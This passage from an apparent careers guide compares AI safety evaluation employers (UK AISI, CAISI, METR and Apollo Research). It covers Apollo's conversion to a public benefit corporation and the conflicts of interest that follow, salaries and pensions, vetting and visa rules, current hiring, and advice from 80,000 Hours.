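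Apollo has chosen a different way to fund its work. It began under a fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that housed it and handled its charitable money. In January 2026, Apollo said it was leaving to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) because growing demand for its research and evaluations would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. An outside firm valued the intellectual property Apollo wanted to take, and the new company paid the nonprofit that amount. The venture firm 50Y led the company's first investment round.

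Apollo is offering its monitoring software first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, which could easily include the developers whose models it evaluates. The obvious objection is that Apollo might go easy on a customer or a company it wants as one. Investors and any staff who hold shares would benefit from such sales.

The conflict is sharpest in the embedded work on monitoring, where Apollo would be judging either its own product or a competing monitor that the developer had built itself, as many developers do.

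Apollo is responding by keeping the product team separate from research, continuing to take some philanthropic money, and reserving "mission seats" on its board. Their holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and have a special mandate to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the first seat. Apollo also published norms on conflicts of interest two months before it announced the change.

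These safeguards are better than nothing, but only one of the board's three seats was a mission seat when Apollo announced them. If the board grows to six seats, two will be mission seats. In either case, the other directors could outvote the mission directors on a simple majority vote. Apollo says it is still working on further protections. An applicant who cares about this could ask whether a mission director can block a sale to a company that Apollo is evaluating.

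### Whether new audit laws will help

Some of the demand for outside scrutiny will soon come from law. Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law of this kind. However, developers won't necessarily have to choose METR or Apollo as their auditor.

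METR knows enough to do some of this work, and it refuses developers' money, which would help it qualify as independent. The personal ties that Gyges describes could still disqualify it if Illinois judges independence as strictly as accountants do. The work would also strain METR's staff, since six people at one company is already a lot for an organisation of its size. Yearly audits of several developers would leave little time for the open-ended research that draws people to METR. Cotra considers auditing a valuable role for outside groups but thinks investigation is more urgent, so METR may not want the job.

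Apollo's method is a better fit for auditing, since testing a list of stated claims and publishing the outcome is close to what auditors do. Its business fits less well, because selling monitoring software to a developer and then auditing that developer's safety would be hard to defend. Apollo might have to choose, for each client, whether to sell the software or do the audit.

Large consultancies may end up doing much of the auditing. Anthropic already uses Accenture as an evaluator, and a firm of that size could staff several audits at once. It would still need to know what a good test looks like. METR has contributed to two standards for evaluation methods, STREAM and AEF-1, so its staff could shape audits that consultancies carry out.

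## Pay, entry requirements and later careers

In Britain and the United States, the independent evaluator advertises higher technical salaries than the government institute. The difference is very large in the United States, while in London it depends on the offer.

### Advertised salaries

The pay range for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes from its *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026. The figures for the American centre come from NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 advert for a research scientist. Apollo Research's range comes from its 2026 advert, *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*.

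METR's pay has risen quickly. It offered research engineers $180,000 to $420,000 in 2024. A March 2026 posting started at $250,000, and by June METR (2026) was offering technical staff at least $285,548 and was open to paying exceptional researchers well above the top of its range. The highest range is in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, an August advert for people who can investigate serious security incidents inside AI developers.

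| Employer | Post | Advertised salary | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Research scientist or engineer | £65,000 to £145,000, plus pension | September 2026 |
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | AI research scientist | $120,579 to $195,200 | December 2025 |
| METR | Technical staff | $250,000 to $450,000 | March 2026 |
| METR | Technical staff | $285,548 to $503,116 | June 2026 |
| METR | Cyberforensics | $402,048 to $578,583 | August 2026 |
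| Apollo Research | Research scientist or engineer | £100,000 to £200,000, plus equity | 2026 |

### A worked example in London

Suppose UK AISI offers a researcher £115,000, the top of its Level 5. Only £61,620 of that is base salary. The other £53,380 is a "technical allowance", which arrives in the same paycheck and which staff can spend however they like. The split matters because the institute's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base:

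£61,620 × 0.2897 ≈ £17,850

Salary and pension contribution total about £132,850. Applying the percentage to the full £115,000 would give a contribution of about £33,300, nearly twice the real one. Everyone at Level 5 has the same base, so a rise within the level adds nothing to the pension. Levels 6 and 7 also share a base, so a promotion from £135,000 to £145,000 would leave the contribution unchanged.

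If Apollo offered the same person £115,000, it would have to pay in about 15.5% of salary to match the institute's pension contribution. Apollo Research calls its pension matching "competitive" but doesn't advertise a rate. At £150,000, the middle of its range, Apollo's offer would be worth about £17,000 more than the institute's even with no pension contribution. This comparison treats a pound of pension as equal to a pound of salary, but salary is worth more to someone who needs to pay rent in London now.

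This comparison leaves out Apollo's equity because it has no public price and could end up worth a lot or nothing. Apollo's October 2025 advert, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, had the same salary range and didn't mention equity, so Apollo seems to have added shares on top of existing pay when it became a company with investors. Applicants may want to ask what fraction of the company the offer represents and what happens to their shares if they leave.

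The pay gap may be widest for people at the start of their careers. UK AISI's Level 3 pays £65,000 to £75,000, while Apollo's range starts at £100,000. But Apollo might not hire everyone the institute would put at Level 3, so the gap may partly reflect differences in who gets hired.

### The gap between the two American employers

CAISI's highest advertised salary was about $90,000 below the bottom of METR's June range, a difference of more than $360,000 before tax over four years. The adverts are several months apart, but an ordinary federal pay rise would be far too small to close the gap. Seniority doesn't explain it either, since the higher of CAISI's two grades was for people who had already designed and led AI evaluation research.

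METR also matches staff retirement savings up to 8% of salary, which would add about $22,800 at the bottom of the June range. NIST advertises comprehensive federal benefits but doesn't state their dollar value. In its general recruitment notice, METR compares its pay with Bay Area technology jobs "excluding equity", so people who leave a successful developer for METR could still give up a lot of money.

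Time off is harder to compare. UK AISI gives at least 25 days of annual leave, eight public holidays and five days for learning. METR and Apollo both offer unlimited leave, so the time staff actually take depends on how much they feel able to take. Apollo's careers page also lists lunch and dinner at weekends, which suggests that some staff are in the office then. METR offers new parents 21 weeks of leave. Apollo offers them six months on full or partial pay, but its adverts don't specify which.

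### Nationality, vetting and contract terms

CAISI employs only US citizens and expects them to work in person. For a CAISI research post advertised on the federal jobs site, NIST also required recruits to pass a drug test and to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that. Someone who joins from an AI developer and still holds its shares should expect to declare them, and might have to sell them or stay out of work on that company.

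The post was also for a fixed term, which NIST could extend for up to four years without a new competition, and it could require a one-year trial. Employment ends after the trial unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person advances the public interest. The agency may consider its own needs as well as the person's performance, so good work might not be enough. After the changes of director in 2026, a recruit also couldn't count on having the same director at the end of the year.

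UK AISI is much more open to foreigners in technical jobs. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, says the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these roles and sponsor their visas. Other staff must meet the civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status.

Security vetting limits this openness. The red-team advert listed a criminal record check and basic personnel clearance as requirements before appointment, and eligibility for a Counter Terrorism Check as a strong preference. That check and the next level, Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent UK residence. Developed Vetting, a higher level, usually requires ten. Not every role needs vetting, so a researcher who has just moved to Britain can still get a job at the institute, but some of the work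 most specific to government may be closed to them for years.

METR can probably sponsor an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. Most companies have to enter a lottery for these visas, but METR is exempt because it is a nonprofit. This helps foreign researchers who want to work in the US, since CAISI won't hire them. Apollo sponsors visas in Britain and the US, though it doesn't guarantee sponsorship for every role or candidate. Now that Apollo is a for-profit company, it probably can't use METR's exemption, so foreign researchers may find it easier to join its London office.

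### What applicants have to show

The entry requirements differ most on formal research experience. CAISI wanted a record of high-quality, peer-reviewed publications and at least a year of specialised experience, and didn't accept a degree as a substitute. UK AISI also looks for publications at leading machine-learning conferences, but lists them as an example of what a good candidate might have. It was open to hiring at every level from junior to principal scientist. Apollo welcomes self-taught applicants and requires neither a formal background nor industry experience.

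METR's most recent evaluation job, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, was closer to engineering than to academic research. In the August 2026 listing, METR asked for strong software skills, speed, and enough attention to detail to spot bugs in transcripts. Research taste and good writing were optional. But METR required eight years of professional experience for a cloud infrastructure job.

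Knowing how to use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, is useful at three of the four employers. Inspect is also Apollo's main testing framework, and METR runs it on its own cloud systems. Apollo suggests that applicants prepare by building tests in Inspect.

The selection processes overlap too. UK AISI uses one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews for technical roles. Apollo has a take-home task of up to two and a half hours, followed by three role-specific interviews and one with its leaders. METR often adds an in-person work trial of about two days, and pays candidates for it where visa rules allow. NIST's process began with a review of only the first two pages of a résumé, so if an academic sent a full publication list, NIST might not have seen their relevant qualifications.

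### Who is hiring

A person who wanted government work in November 2026 had almost nowhere to apply. NIST listed all six CAISSI teams as not hiring. The only opening its page mentioned was a research associateship with the Applied Systems team. The associateship is run through the National Academies and takes applications in February and August. The centre also had no permanent director, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had expected to announce one within weeks of Chris Fall's resignation in July.

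UK AISI listed no open technical research roles in late November either, though it was looking for a workplace technology engineer to support its staff. This was probably a pause in hiring, since the institute was recruiting red-teamers until the end of September and the Treasury promised it more money in October. Still, someone who needs a research job this winter can't count on finding one there.

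The independent evaluators looked more promising. Apollo said on its careers page at the end of November that it was hiring. METR was recruiting evaluation and cyberforensics staff in August, though both vacancies may have closed since.

### Moves between government, evaluators and developers

Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining UK AISI, announced in 2026 that he would leave to start a new nonprofit for alignment research in the San Francisco Bay Area. Working in government didn't prevent him from moving on, but he already had a strong reputation when he joined. He thinks people early in their careers can also do well at the institute, and writes in *Reflections on AISI* that there are few better places to combine a public mission with cutting-edge safety research.

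Paul Christiano ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew. The US Department of Commerce appointed him head of AI safety at the American centre in 2024, but by June 2026 his biography for MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, listed him as a technical adviser at the centre.

In September the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board and its safety committee. In its announcement, the foundation described his work at the American centre in the present tense, which suggests he still works there. The foundation evidently valued his government experience. The overlap is awkward because the centre tests OpenAI's models, and he would need to stay out of decisions where the two jobs conflict.

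Experience at a developer seems to have counted against Collin Burns, whom CAISI lost as director within days in April 2026. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a Washington Post report relayed by MeriTalk, he had to leave after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. A Commerce official said in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) that the department had moved in a different direction while Burns was still joining, but did not give his former employer as the reason.

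These cases don't show what usually happens to people who leave. All three men were senior, which is partly why their moves were public. An engineer's move from UK AISI to a bank would not normally be announced. Most of the documented moves are also from developers into government and the evaluators. UK AISI advertises the chance to work with former Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind staff, but neither it nor METR says in its adverts where its own former staff went. Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team there, which suggests that developers want evaluators' skills, but this is only one case.

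Public servants can face restrictions if they later join a developer. NIST's advert included no ban on such a move. But US ethics law permanently bars former federal employees from trying to influence the government for someone else on a specific matter involving particular parties if they worked on it personally and substantially. A former CAISI tester could therefore work at OpenAI, but probably couldn't represent the company to the government over an evaluation they had run. British civil servants come under business appointment rules, which can delay some outside jobs or attach conditions to them. Applicants to either institute may want to ask how these rules would apply to their grade before accepting.

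### What 80,000 Hours advises

The guides from 80,000 Hours cover both kinds of work but don't compare these four employers directly, so readers have to infer its view on, say, METR versus CAISI from separate guides to policy and technical research. 80,000 Hours also helps to recruit for the field through its job board, where the page *UK Government, AI Security Institute* listed six open roles in June 2026.

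80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, as it stood in June 2026, argues that people inside government can make a big difference because putting good ideas into practice is often harder than thinking of them. But it warns of long hours, low job security and a higher risk of accidentally doing harm than in most other governance careers, for example by giving the impression that officials have a risk under control when they don't. That last warning applies closely to government testers, whose evaluations could reassure people even when nobody has the power to act on a bad result.

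The same guide generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influence on AI policy, because promotion is slow. It is more positive about people who already have plenty of career capital, its term for the skills, contacts and reputation gained from a job. This advice doesn't fit technical jobs at CAISSI well, because even a fairly junior researcher there can run the tests. It better fits someone hoping to use an administrative job there as a way into policy.

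80,000 Hours' fullest guide to American policy workplaces is *The US AI policy landscape*, dated November 2025 in the organisation's *Working in US AI policy*. It suggests judging a job's career capital by the contacts, knowledge, skills and credentials it would provide. For people early in their careers, it usually puts these ahead of working on AI specifically, but it says those who expect the most important decisions within three to five years may want to focus on AI sooner.

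For technical work, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* cites METR's work on safety standards as an exciting example. It encourages strong software engineers to apply for research jobs straight away, even without a machine-learning background. It also gives a rough test of fit suggested by Google DeepMind's safety team, which is whether a candidate can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. The general advice still seems useful, but parts of the guide are old. Its main salary figure, a 2020 median of $222,000 for Bay Area software engineers, is well below METR's current minimum.

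The policy and technical guides both emphasise personal fit. According to the technical guide, fit will probably matter more than which type of role someone chooses, and the November 2025 guide says a poor fit often leads to burnout. As of July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* lists CAISI among its top organisations, but not METR or Apollo. That list is for policy research, so it doesn't rank government above independent testing.

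Neither type of employer does better on all of the November 2025 questions. A government tester would meet more officials and learn how policy gets made, while a METR researcher embedded at a developer would meet more people in the industry and see how companies monitor their agents. METR and Apollo staff have stronger credentials than staff at the American centre, CAISI, in one respect, which is that they can usually show future employers published work. Secret evaluations may be just as good, but researchers can't put the details on a résumé, and CAISI's own advert asked applicants for peer-reviewed publications.
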